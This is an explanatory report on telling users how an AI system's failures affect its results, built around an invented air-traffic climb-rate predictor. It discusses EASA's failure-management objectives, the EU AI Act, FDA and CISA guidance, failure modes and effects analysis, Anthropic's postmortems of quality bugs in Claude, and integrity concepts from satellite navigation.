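# Telling users how an AI system's failure affects its results

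## Failures, their effects and reliance

An AI-based system is a product with one or more machine-learned models at its core, plus the data feeds, network, ordinary software and display that make those models useful. When any part fails, the end user, meaning the person who acts on the results in their work (such as a pilot, nurse or plant operator), has to decide whether the results are still good enough to act on, and what to do if they are not. A failure notice is any message, alert or signal that informs the end user of the failure and its effect on the results.

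In aviation, the requirement to notify users of failures comes from a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA asks designers to make a system diagnose its failures and inform the end user of them, including their effect on results. The paper is early guidance, not law, but EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that it has since published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (November 2025) and a proposed new issue of the paper (June 2026).

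### An invented tool for predicting climbs

A hypothetical tool illustrates these ideas. It predicts how fast each aircraft will climb, in feet per minute, and shows the number next to the aircraft on an air traffic controller's screen. The controller uses it to judge whether a climbing aircraft will be safely above another by the time their paths cross. The controller can also work without the tool by watching the radar, drawing on experience of the aircraft type and leaving a bigger margin.

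This invented tool is loosely modelled on a case in EASA's concept paper, where a neural network estimates climb and descent rates inside the software that computes flight trajectories for Europe's air traffic network. That case has four groups of end users: airline flight dispatchers, controllers (en route and in airport towers), staff who manage the flow of traffic, and the tactical team of the Network Manager, which balances traffic against capacity across the whole network. The software computes about 300 million trajectories a day, and most decisions that depend on them are several steps removed from the climb rate. The invented tool is simpler, and its errors can affect a decision more directly, because its one user reads the number and may act on it within a minute.

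### From cause to consequence

Suppose the sensor that supplies the tool with air temperature fails just as warm air moves in. The software keeps passing the last reading to the model. Aircraft climb more slowly in warm air, so the predictions are too high.

One aircraft is climbing through 29,000 feet. Another is flying level at 33,000 feet, and their paths cross in three minutes. The tool predicts a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, which would put the first aircraft at 35,000 feet by then, 2,000 feet above the other. In fact it climbs at 1,500 feet per minute and reaches 33,500 feet, which leaves 500 feet between the two aircraft instead of the 1,000 the controller needs.

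The dead sensor is the cause. The failure effect is what the cause does to the output. Here, it makes the prediction 500 feet per minute too high. The consequence for the task is that two aircraft get too close together.

A controller mostly needs to know a failure's effect and consequence, while an engineer has to start from the sensor. A controller who reads "temperature input fault" must work out that temperature matters to the prediction, in which direction, and by roughly how much, while separating traffic. A controller who reads that predicted climb rates may be 500 feet per minute too high can stop the lower aircraft's climb at 32,000 feet until the other has passed.

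Knowing the cause of a failure can be little help to users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025, though nobody had changed the models. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, until a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Other users saw nothing wrong. Somebody using Claude to write code would have learned very little from "We have a routing error", but "Some answers from this model are worse than usual today" would have given them a reason to check the code again.

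Sometimes, though, knowing the cause of a failure lets a user work out how far the damage goes, or repair it. For example, a controller who knows that the temperature reading is stale and has a fresh one from another source can correct for it.

The consequence of a failure's effect depends on what surrounds the system. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* uses a driverless train whose vision model sometimes misses an obstacle. Fenced track, platform doors that open only when a train is in the station and pressure sensors in the train's doors make a miss less likely to hurt anyone. Similarly, a climb prediction that is 500 feet per minute too high does no harm when no other aircraft is nearby. The designer can know the effect in advance, but often only the controller, who can see the traffic, can tell what the consequence will be.

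### Inaccurate, late or unavailable

A failure can make the output inaccurate, late or unavailable. EASA's trajectory case lists nearly the same effects, "lost, incorrect, delayed". A single cause can produce any of these effects, depending on how the software responds to it.

When the temperature sensor fails, software that reuses the last reading produces an inaccurate prediction. Software that retries the sensor for 40 seconds before switching to another source produces a late one. The late prediction may be correct, but an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 1,000 feet in those 40 seconds, and the controller may already have had to decide. Software that stops calculating when it has no temperature reading leaves the prediction blank.

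A missing prediction at least leaves an obvious blank, but an inaccurate one can look like any other, which makes it a silent failure. A late prediction can also become inaccurate if the screen does not show its age, because the controller will assume it describes the aircraft now.

One cause can also have several effects at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a change made that March to the company's coding tool, Claude Code. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour away, the tool was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model no longer had a record of why it had done things, so its work became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the service from reusing stored input. Anthropic believes this is why some users' usage allowances drained faster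 than expected, bringing them closer to getting no output at all.

### Failures, ordinary errors and known limitations

A failure means that the system no longer performs as specified. Plenty of wrong results are nothing of the kind.

Say the makers of the climb tool promise a prediction within 200 feet per minute of the truth for 95% of climbs. One miss in twenty is then ordinary error, the price of using the tool at all. When the dead sensor pushes prediction after prediction 500 feet per minute too high, that is a failure. A known limitation is different again. If the makers trained the model only on airliners, and the manual warns that its predictions for military jets are poor, the controller can learn this once and remember it, because it will be just as true next week. *Planning for Mistakes* has a similar case, a train's vision model that detects adults on the track but misses children,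 because the training images contained none. (That is a *known* limitation only once somebody has found it and written it down.)

It is hard to tell a failure from ordinary error by looking at a few results. With a 5% miss rate, a controller should expect one miss in twenty climbs, but chance alone will produce three or more about 7.5% of the time. That figure assumes that misses are independent, and they usually are not. As *Planning for Mistakes* points out, a model's mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of input, so a bad run may only mean that many difficult aircraft came through close together. Anthropic had far more data than any controller, but in both of its incidents its staff at first found the complaints hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback.

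The definition depends heavily on the system having a specification. Aviation systems have one, but a general-purpose chatbot barely does, which makes it harder to say what counts as a failure. Three weeks before the change that contained the bug, Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to cut long waits, and had explained this in the product. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision in April. Nothing had malfunctioned, so this was not a failure by the strict definition, though the distinction probably mattered little to users whose code had got worse.

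### Relying on the output, and not relying on it

A failure notice should change the user's reliance on the system. Appropriate reliance means using the output when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called them misuse and disuse of automation. Reliance is what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. A controller might distrust the climb tool and still go along with it because the sector is busy.

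A high success rate does not establish appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that someone who follows an accurate system every time will do well but is only complying with it. An air traffic controller who accepts every climb prediction will do well while the tool works, but when a sensor fails, the same habit can put two aircraft only 500 feet apart.

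People both reject correct AI advice and accept wrong advice, sometimes in the same session. In the *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) experiment, teams answered questions with the help of AI models. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and they gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with one. These percentages have different denominators, so they do not show that underreliance did twice the harm. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, the 1.7% figure rose above 10%. The teams seem to have taken agreement as a sign of correctness, which is reasonable unless the sources share a fault, as when two screens show readings from the same dead sensor.

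Underreliance and overreliance may not do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) looks at community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisor and her colleagues, and is no worse off than before the chatbot existed. A worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The air traffic controller is in much the same position, since ignoring a sound prediction wastes some fuel and effort, while believing a bad one can bring two aircraft too close together. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it holds only as long as the fallback (the backup system, manual method or other source that the user turns to) works well. If controllers have not worked without the tool for two years, or if planners have sent them more traffic on the assumption that it works, underreliance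 is no longer a minor mistake.

Without a notice, people adjust how much they rely on a system by seeing it make mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Somewhat surprisingly, errors on easy tasks did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. Mistakes in a diagram do little harm, so people can safely learn from them. An air traffic controller who had seen months of good predictions would still trust the system in the first minutes of a failure, and would lose that trust by watching aircraft come too close.

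### Why "AI can make mistakes" is no help on the day

Many AI products display a permanent line to the effect that AI can make mistakes. The line is true, and it was equally true yesterday. In terms of probability, a message should change a user's estimate that the system has failed according to

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{failed})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{working})}$$

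A permanent line is on the screen whether or not the system has failed, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of a failure. A notice that appears in 90% of shifts with a failure and 1% of shifts without one is 90 times as likely to appear in a shift with a failure. A controller who would have put the chance of a failure at 1% should put it at about 48% after seeing that notice.

Evidence on whether a permanent line makes people more careful in general is not encouraging. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw advice, under ChatGPT's name, that always disagreed with their diagnosis. Some students also saw a prominent warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.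 The students also gave the advice little weight to begin with, so a warning had little trust to reduce. People who trust a system more might react differently.

Most people already know that generative AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, in which 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% thought it never does. Respondents disliked general reminders that AI gets things wrong and preferred wording that urged them to check the results. Some also wanted to know how to check. These stated preferences may not match what people do, but it is hard to see how a user could act on a reminder of something they already believe.

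A notice about a particular failure can help users work out which of their past results to check. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice that Anthropic issued in 2025. It named the affected model, Claude Opus 4.1, and the period, from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28. It also described what users might have noticed, such as malformed responses and answers that seemed less intelligent. Someone who had used that model on August 26 could check that day's work. The notice came too late to help them avoid the problem, because Anthropic had already undone the change that caused it.

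## What regulators say users must be told

The closest thing to a rulebook on failure notices is a section of less than two pages in the 283-page concept paper that EASA published in March 2024. The section, headed "Failure management", contains four objectives, numbered HF-31 to HF-34 (HF for human factors). For three of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", its early view of how a designer could show that a system meets the objective. Other regulators have addressed some of the same issues, but mostly by specifying what users should know before they start work.

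### The four objectives

Under HF-31, a system should be able to diagnose a failure and present "the pertinent information" to the end user. Under the means of compliance, users should learn the nature of the problem, its cause and its effect on the system's work. EASA's examples of these effects are "inaccurate predictions, delayed responses, or complete unavailability of the system". Colours or sounds should draw the user's attention, in keeping with existing rules such as CS 25.1322, which governs alerts to flight crews.

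The climb tool could meet all of this with the message "Temperature input lost at 14:05. Predicted climb rates may be up to 500 feet per minute too high." However, "Temperature fault: predictions inaccurate" would arguably meet it too. EASA asks for the effect but not its size, its direction or when it began, which a controller needs to know to judge whether a planned 2,000 feet between two aircraft is still enough. EASA does want users to know the "nature and scope" of the failure, and may intend "scope" to cover these details. It also gives as much weight to the cause as to the effect, which suits an engineer better than a controller.

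HF-31 also starts from a diagnosis, but some failures are never diagnosed. Suppose a monitor, a separate component that checks the model's work, detects that recent predictions have drifted away from what the radar shows but cannot identify the cause. If the system waits for a diagnosis before telling the controller, the controller keeps using inaccurate predictions in the meantime. Nothing under failure management covers this case. EASA's chapter on risk mitigation comes closer. It suggests monitoring the model's output in real time, handing over to a traditional backup, and letting users switch off the AI function so that erroneous outputs do not distract them. But EASA offers these measures to compensate for gaps in the evidence about how well designers trained and explained the model, and the chapter does not address what to tell users.

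Under HF-32, the system should propose a solution. Where applicable, this includes a workaround, such as a backup system, a manual process or another source of information, with clear instructions for using it. EASA also wants users to have an estimate of the repair time, progress updates and a source of help. Much of this resembles good practice for office IT support, but a controller with two aircraft converging in three minutes has no use for a support line. The repair estimate is more useful to traffic flow staff, who decide how many aircraft to send into the sector over the next hour. A designer with several groups of users would probably do better to split this information between them than to put it all in one message.

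Under HF-33, the system should support the user in carrying out the solution. The means of compliance describes only one way to do this, in which the system proposes a fix, the user confirms it, and the system resolves the failure. For example, the climb tool might offer to switch to a second source of temperature data, and the controller would press "accept". This works if the part of the software making the offer is still working correctly. It doesn't help when the controller has to do the job by hand, which is when support might matter most. In that case, the tool could replace the prediction with each aircraft's measured climb over the last minute.

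When a user enters a wrong value and then corrects it, EASA asks the system to confirm the correction. Oddly, HF-33 has no matching step for a failure the system fixes in itself. A controller who has started adding wider margins needs that confirmation to know when to stop, though the progress updates in HF-32 may provide it.

HF-34 is the shortest of the four and has no means of compliance. Under HF-34, the system should tell users that it logs its failures for later analysis. Users need only know that the logs exist, and EASA gives no reason for telling them. One plausible reason is that a controller who knows the system is recording the failure can attend to the traffic instead of taking notes. Another is fairness, since a log of a failing tool may well also show what its user did next. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on EASA's plans, the European Cockpit Association,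 which represents pilots, argues that nobody should use the data pilots generate to punish them.

### How guidance can become an obligation

Designers are not legally required to follow HF-31. In the paper's foreword, EASA says the objectives are usable but the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". A separate chapter adjusts the objectives to how critical an application is and how much it does on its own, so even a designer who chooses to follow the paper might not have to meet every objective.

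When a manufacturer seeks approval for a new system, EASA may still refer to the paper's objectives in a certification review item, a document that sets out how the agency and the manufacturer will settle a technical question.

EASA has gone further with the first issue of its concept paper, from December 2021. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) asks applicants to show compliance with each applicable objective in that issue. It is a special condition, which is a requirement that EASA adds when its existing specifications do not cover something new in a design. Manufacturers had proposed neural networks for their aircraft, and EASA judged that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not deal adequately with explainability or ethics. Because the condition refers to the first issue, it does not make HF-31 to HF-34 of the second issue binding. EASA could adopt those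 four objectives in the same way, so a manufacturer planning a product for the 2030s would be unwise to ignore them.

### The proposed rules and the next concept paper

EASA's November 2025 notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, is meant to turn such thinking into rules. EASA says the proposed specifications respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

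It is less clear what they would require of a failure notice. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site about drone regulation, summarises specification DS.AI.170, which covers human-centred design, including explanations for the operator, awareness of the situation shared between human and AI, a changing division of tasks, and error management. In the concept paper, however, "error management" covers mistakes people make in using the system, and failure management has a separate heading. The summary is therefore weak evidence that the proposal contains a successor to HF-31, and no evidence that EASA has dropped it.

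Other parts of the proposal would produce the facts that a notice to users needs. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records for oversight, investigations and continuous safety improvement. An organisation could do all of this, find in March that the climb tool had been overestimating since January, and fix it in April without telling any controllers. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association warns that an AI system may stop answering when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or may make up an answer, without alerting the user.

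EASA has also narrowed the proposal to exclude some of the hardest failures. According to 120magl, it covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems whose failure could be catastrophic or systems that keep learning while in service. A model whose behaviour shifts from week to week because it is still training should therefore not reach a controller's screen under these rules. The rules could still allow a fixed model, whose accuracy may decline just as unnoticeably when conditions change.

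The proposal is a general framework, and EASA plans a second one to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for each domain. The plan for this work in EASA's terms of reference includes the regulations on air traffic services and controllers' licences. Any binding duty on the makers of a real climb tool to notify controllers of its failures will probably come from this work.

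EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment in June, with a deadline of 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit facts and rules) and what EASA calls Level 3 systems. The climb tool is Level 1 because it assists a person who makes every decision. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person supervises. At Level 3, the person may be somewhere else or not present at all.

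EASA's announcement does not mention failure management, but failure notices matter more at Level 3. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the new issue, describes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. A controller who works with climb predictions all day may notice that they look wrong, but a remote supervisor is very unlikely to, so if a failure raises no alert, in practice nobody is overseeing the system. EASA also proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human overseer and would be the first to receive a failure notice.

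Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 AI systems, or Level 3 systems that a person can override, before 2035.

### What aircraft makers already owe the crew

Pilots had a right to be told about failures as they happened long before machine learning. In EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes (CS-25), rule CS 25.1309 requires that information about unsafe system operating conditions reach the flight crew so that they can take corrective action. A companion rule, CS 25.1302, requires clear information on the flight deck, in a form that suits the urgency of the task, and equipment that behaves predictably and lets the crew intervene. These rules are technical standards, not legislation. They become binding when they enter the certification basis for an aircraft type, after which the manufacturer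 must comply or show an equivalent level of safety.

The older rule, CS 25.1309, applies when there is danger, and HF-31 when a system fails. If a cockpit tool that recommends the most fuel-efficient altitude for an airliner fails and recommends the wrong one, the airline wastes money but nobody is at risk. HF-31 would require a message in that case, but CS 25.1309 probably would not. A camera-based landing aid that works as specified but cannot see through thick fog has not failed, so HF-31 does not clearly apply. However, a crew relying on it could be in an unsafe condition that CS 25.1309 would cover.

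The purpose of the older rule, CS 25.1309, is corrective action, so designers have to ask what the crew could do with each message. The newer HF-31 calls for the cause, nature, scope and effect of a failure, but leaves designers to work out which of these a busy person can use. However, CS 25.1309 covers flight crews and does not apply to the controller with the climb tool, whose workstation comes under other rules.

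### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop high-risk systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. A deployer is often not the end user. When a nurse uses a system at work, for example, the deployer is the hospital.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the deployer the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If the climb tool came under this article, its manual would have to explain that a frozen temperature reading can make predictions too high. A controller could act on that warning only if they knew the reading had frozen, and they may not have the manual at hand.

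Article 14 comes closer to requiring that users be told of failures while the system is running. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can monitor its operation, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", disregard its output and stop it. There is a decent argument that this already requires failure notices, because nobody can detect a silent failure by watching the output. If the software detects that the sensor is dead and doesn't display this, it prevents overseers from doing what the article is meant to let them do. The argument against is that Article 14 requires overseers to have these abilities but leaves the means open, in proportion to the risk. A provider might comply by showing the raw temperature next to the prediction and training controllers to check it. That would be a poor design for a busy sector, but nothing in the article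 clearly forbids it.

Article 15 requires consistent accuracy and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults. A provider may achieve this resilience with backups or fail-safe plans, but these can leave users worse off if nobody explains them. If a tool switches to a cruder backup model without notice, it keeps producing numbers, and the controller continues to allow only for the original model's smaller errors.

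Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The article also requires employers to inform workers, but before they put a high-risk system into use rather than when it fails.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the EU's main aviation regulation, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as recruitment and electricity supply, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products start on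 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Aviation is regulated separately, so those dates do not directly determine when a controller or pilot will benefit. Article 108 of the Act amends the aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. Section 2 contains Articles 8 to 15, so the provisions on instructions, oversight and robustness will carry over in whatever form the aviation rules give them. The deployer's duties to monitor, report and suspend use are in Article 26, which belongs to Section 3, so the amendment would not give those duties to an air traffic service that uses a climb tool, although aviation has its own occurrence-reporting rules.

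### Medical devices and industrial plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. Most of its recommendations for informing users concern the labelling, which includes the manual. The labelling should tell users that the device uses AI, what the model's inputs and outputs are, how well it performed in testing, and what its known limitations are. The FDA also has recommendations on testing whether people understand this information. Under the draft, manufacturers who plan to monitor performance after sale should explain how they will communicate the results to users. A hospital might then learn that a scan-reading model has become less accurate on images from a new type of scanner. It would probably find out weeks after the first bad reading, but still soon enough to recheck the affected scans.

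The transparency principles that the FDA issued with its Canadian and British counterparts in June 2024 go a little further toward live notices, mentioning on-screen warnings that appear at a particular stage of the work or in response to a trigger. Neither document is binding.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Writing mainly for the organisations that own and run the plants, the agencies advise keeping people involved in decisions, building in fail-safes so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations, and planning for incidents. They also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skill to run the plant manually. The advice is sensible, and most of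 it has to be carried out long before anything breaks. Each plant and its suppliers must still decide what the control-room screen should display when a model starts to give bad advice.

### Before use or at the moment of failure

| Text | Recipient | Content | Timing | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, HF-31 to HF-34 | End user | The failure, its cause and effect, a workaround, repair time, the existence of logs | At failure | Guidance |
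| CS 25.1309 and CS 25.1302 | Flight crew | Unsafe system conditions, in clear and usable form | When the condition arises | Binding through an aircraft's certification |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, circumstances that affect accuracy | Before use | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028; aviation only through its own rules |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | Whatever they need to detect problems and intervene | During use, with no set message | As for Article 13 |
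| AI Act, Article 15 | Deployer | Accuracy levels, in the instructions | Before use | As for Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Provider and authorities; workers | Risks and serious incidents; for workers, the fact that the system will be in use | After the deployer finds a problem; for workers, before use | Law, from the same dates, but not carried into aviation by Article 108 |
| FDA draft guidance | Device users | Inputs, outputs, performance, limitations, some monitoring results | Mostly before use | Guidance |
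| CISA and partners | Plant owners and operators | Risks, training needs, fail-safes, incident plans | Mostly before use | Guidance |

The texts written specifically about AI mostly set rules for manuals rather than alarms. HF-31 is the main exception, and Article 14 may be a second, depending on how courts and standards bodies read it. Broader safety law does cover alarms, because CS 25.1309 requires live notices and applies to AI on a large aeroplane as much as to a hydraulic pump. However, the only text in the table that calls for designers to explain how a failure has affected an AI system's results is guidance, and the binding rule on live notices does not mention results.

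The emphasis on documents is understandable, since a regulator can read a manual before approving a product, and known limitations belong in one. Users may still have some protection where AI rules don't require alarms, because the product rules that also apply already require some. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, for example, requires a power-failure alarm on any device if the patient's safety depends on its external power supply.

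An alarm for loss of power is easy to require because a simple circuit can detect the loss, but no such circuit can detect that a model has begun to misread scans or overestimate climb rates. A law that required an alarm for every wrong result would require a monitor that could tell right results from wrong ones, and anyone with such a monitor would have little need for the model.

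## Tracing each failure to its effect on the output

Designers have to work out the effect of a dead temperature sensor, and of every other failure they can think of, months before a controller needs a notice about one. The standard method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system.

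*Planning for Mistakes* contrasts FMEA with fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backward from an accident, such as a passenger trapped in a train door, to the events that could have caused it. FMEA suits failure notices better because the system often has evidence of a broken part, and the user needs to know the consequences.

### Building the table

The team first lists the system's parts. For the climb tool, these are the data sources, the preprocessing software that cleans and converts the data, the model, the server it runs on, the network and the display. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) also counts people as a part. This is sensible, because a technician who installs the wrong model file can do as much damage as a failed sensor.

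The next step is to list the ways each part can fail, which engineers call failure modes. People tend to think of a part as either working or broken, and so miss the cases in between. A related method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), helps people find these cases with a fixed list of guidewords, including NO, MORE, LESS, LATE and OTHER THAN. For a predicted climb rate, these correspond to a prediction that is missing, too high, too low, late, or for a different aircraft. A team thinking only about accuracy could easily forget the last two.

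For each failure mode, the team then records four things:

- the effect on the output, with its direction and size
- which outputs it affects, and from when
- whether the user could notice it unaided
- the consequence for the task

A conventional FMEA table also has columns for causes, detection methods and recommended fixes. The detection column alone is not enough for writing notices, because an entry in an engineer's log counts as detection even if the controller never hears of it.

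The team usually has to run a test to measure the size of an effect. It can replay a day of recorded traffic with the temperature frozen at its 06:00 value, then compare the predictions with the aircraft's actual climb rates. If the predictions are 100 feet per minute too high by 08:00 and 500 too high by noon, the team has a figure for the notice and knows how fast the error grows. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes deliberate error injection of this kind among the ways to find rare failures before users do.

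The climb tool is loosely modelled on an experimental climb-rate predictor from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that manages Europe's air traffic network. *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) reports EUROCONTROL's draft FMEA of that predictor. The FMEA ends with 18 requirements, including a backup calculation from an older table of aircraft performance, a validity check on each prediction, and an alarm when predictions take too long. None of them covers telling the people who use the trajectories about a failure.

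The omission is understandable, since the aim was to show that EUROCONTROL's services would keep behaving as specified. The six participants were specialists in safety, software and air traffic management, and none was listed as a working controller, airline dispatcher or flow manager. A team that wants to write notices needs at least one person who does such a job, because engineers can't easily judge what a busy user would notice or do next.

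### The climb tool's failures

The table below covers eight failures of the invented tool. The sizes are made up, but a real team would need figures like them.

| Part and failure | Effect on the output | Outputs affected | Could the controller notice unaided? | Consequence for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data source:** weather feed stops and the software reuses old values | Inaccurate: up to 500 feet per minute too high if the air has warmed, too low if it has cooled | All aircraft, from when the feed stopped | Unlikely, as the numbers look normal | Aircraft too close together, or needlessly wide margins |
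| **Preprocessing:** software reads one airline's weights in kilograms as pounds | Inaccurate: far too high, because the aircraft seem less than half as heavy | That airline's flights | Probably, as the numbers are absurd | Distraction, and distrust of good predictions |
| **Model:** aircraft type absent from the training data | Inaccurate: direction and size unknown | That type only | Perhaps, with experience of the type | Aircraft too close together |
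| **Model:** bad update | Inaccurate: 300 feet per minute too high above 30,000 feet | Aircraft above that height, since the update | Unlikely at first, as it resembles ordinary error | Aircraft too close together |
| **Server:** overload | Late: by up to 40 seconds | All aircraft, in busy periods | Only if the screen shows the prediction's age | A decision made without the prediction or on an old one |
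| **Network:** connection to one workstation drops | Unavailable | All aircraft on that screen | Yes, as the numbers disappear | More work and wider margins |
| **Display:** predictions freeze while the radar picture keeps moving | Late, and increasingly inaccurate | All aircraft on that screen | Not for some minutes | A decision based on an earlier stage of the climb |
| **Display:** software swaps the labels of two aircraft | Inaccurate: each number is right for the other aircraft | Two aircraft | Unlikely if both numbers are plausible | Aircraft too close together |

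The aircraft type missing from the training data is a known limitation if the manual warns about it. It still belongs in the table, because the controller gets a wrong number either way and may not remember the warning.

The overloaded server's 40-second delay is more serious than its length suggests, because heavy traffic causes the overload and predictions therefore arrive late when the controller has the most aircraft to separate. The frozen display may be where the notice would have appeared, so the notice needs another route to the controller.

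The table needs one more row, for predictions that are wrong for no known reason. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating a model's failure as a basic event, one that engineers do not try to break down into causes, because they can rarely say precisely why a model went wrong. The team can still fill in the effect and consequence for this row.

### Losing the output and trusting a wrong one

Safety engineers put the dropped network connection and the stale weather feed in different classes. The dropped connection is a loss of function, while the stale weather feed causes an undetected error, or silent failure. Krastev's summary table makes a similar division. It links eight of the failure cases to incorrect or partial flight plan data and three to a total interruption of the flight planning system, with some overlap. (These are counts of ways to fail and do not indicate how often each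 would happen.)

An undetected error is often worse than an outage because nothing prompts the user to switch to a fallback. It also tends to last longer. Suppose the climb tool goes blank ten times a year for half an hour each time, and once a year a bad update goes unnoticed for three weeks. The controllers spend 5 hours a year without predictions and 504 hours with predictions that may mislead them. Once someone finds the bad update, three weeks of past results are also in doubt, whereas a blank screen produces no wrong results.

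But losing the output can be worse than getting a wrong one if the user has no good fallback, or is halfway through something that depends on the output. It also depends on the size of the error, which is another reason to measure it. A prediction that is off by 50 feet per minute is more useful to a controller than no prediction.

Many FMEA teams capture the difference in a score. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. The dropped connection might score 4 × 5 × 1 = 20, and the stale weather feed 8 × 3 × 9 = 216, although the stale feed happens less often. The ratings are largely judgement, and 216 does not mean eleven times the risk of 20. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to remove the subjectivity by using machine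 learning to predict the scores. A model trained on past ratings would presumably reproduce the raters' habits.

Krastev counts a failure that affects one or a few trajectories against the service's integrity, meaning the correctness of its output, and a failure that affects several or more against its availability. This division would not work for notices. A provider can reasonably treat a service with hundreds of wrong trajectories as down, but the service still appears to be up to users who haven't been told about the failure.

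### The precedent in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has dealt with undetected error for decades. A pilot descending through cloud cannot see that the position on the screen is 60 metres off. EGNOS is Europe's system for correcting and checking GPS signals. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) describes the service as meant for transport in which lives could be at risk if accuracy fell below set limits and users were not warned in time.

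Engineers in this field use six terms that a designer of AI systems can borrow.

| Term | Meaning in satellite navigation | Equivalent for the climb tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close the reported position is to the true one, usually given as the error that 95% of positions stay within | 95% of predictions within 200 feet per minute |
| Integrity | How far the user can trust the position, including the system's ability to give a timely warning when the position is unfit for use | The chance of a dangerously wrong prediction with no timely notice |
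| Continuity | The chance that a service working at the start of an operation keeps working to the end | The chance that predictions last from the controller's decision until the aircraft have passed |
| Availability | The share of time in which the service meets its requirements | The share of a shift with usable predictions |
| Alert limit | The largest error the operation can tolerate before the system must warn the user | The largest error that still leaves enough space between aircraft |
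| Time to alert | The longest allowed delay between the error becoming too large and the warning reaching the user | The longest delay that leaves the controller time to act |

CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026), a document from Fiji's aviation authority, shows that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) still expresses navigation requirements as accuracy, integrity, continuity, availability and functionality.

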